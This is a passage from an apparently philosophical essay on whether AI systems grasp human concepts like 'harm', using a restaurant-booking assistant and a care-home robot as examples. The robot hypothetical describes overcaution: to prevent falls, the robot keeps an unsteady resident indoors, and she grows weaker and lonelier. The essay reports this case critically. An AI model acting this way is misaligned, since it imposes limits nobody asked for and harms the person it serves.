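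The displayed interpretation also may not match what happens inside the AI, as Subramonyam and colleagues acknowledge. A teacher who deleted "frequent names" from the list would have to check the next quiz to see whether the questions had improved or the system still favoured frequent names.

### Routine requests and "harm"

Suppose someone asks an assistant to book a quiet table for dinner, meaning a restaurant without music, and it chooses a table far from the kitchen. She notices the mistake as soon as she sits down, and it spoils only one evening. After a correction or two, the assistant may choose well at every restaurant she is likely to visit, and it then makes no practical difference whether it has her concept of quiet.

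Suppose a care home tells a robot not to harm the residents or let them come to harm. The robot takes harm to mean physical injury, which fits nearly all the examples the staff gave it. One resident loves gardening but is unsteady on her feet, so the robot keeps persuading her to stay in her chair. She never falls, and the robot's safety record is excellent, but she becomes weaker and lonelier. Keeping her indoors for one afternoon never looks like a mistake, so nobody corrects the robot.

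Whether she is being harmed depends partly on what she wants, which the robot could easily misjudge. She may have stopped asking to go out because she thinks the robot will never allow it. An observer that ignored this belief would conclude that she prefers her chair, just as the standard observer concluded that Alice prefers fast food. The staff can't solve the problem by listing everything that counts as harm, because people disagree about what counts and keep applying the word to new cases.

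Giving the robot a concept with the same content as ours wouldn't be enough either. It could defer to people about what "harm" means, as the patient with the odd theory of arthritis defers to his doctor, and still overlook loneliness. It needs to judge new cases roughly as thoughtful people would and to recognise when it should ask them. That requires a similar conception of harm, at least in the respects that matter to the residents. The experiments by Wynn and colleagues suggest that humanlike similarities would help, but they used short descriptions of actions and didn't test how a machine's choices change people's lives over time.

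The care home could replace part of the rule with a routine instruction, such as "Ask a nurse before you discourage a resident from going outside." The staff can check whether the robot obeys this, even if its concept of harm is peculiar. But to realise that the instruction is needed, someone must already understand that keeping a person safe indoors can harm her.
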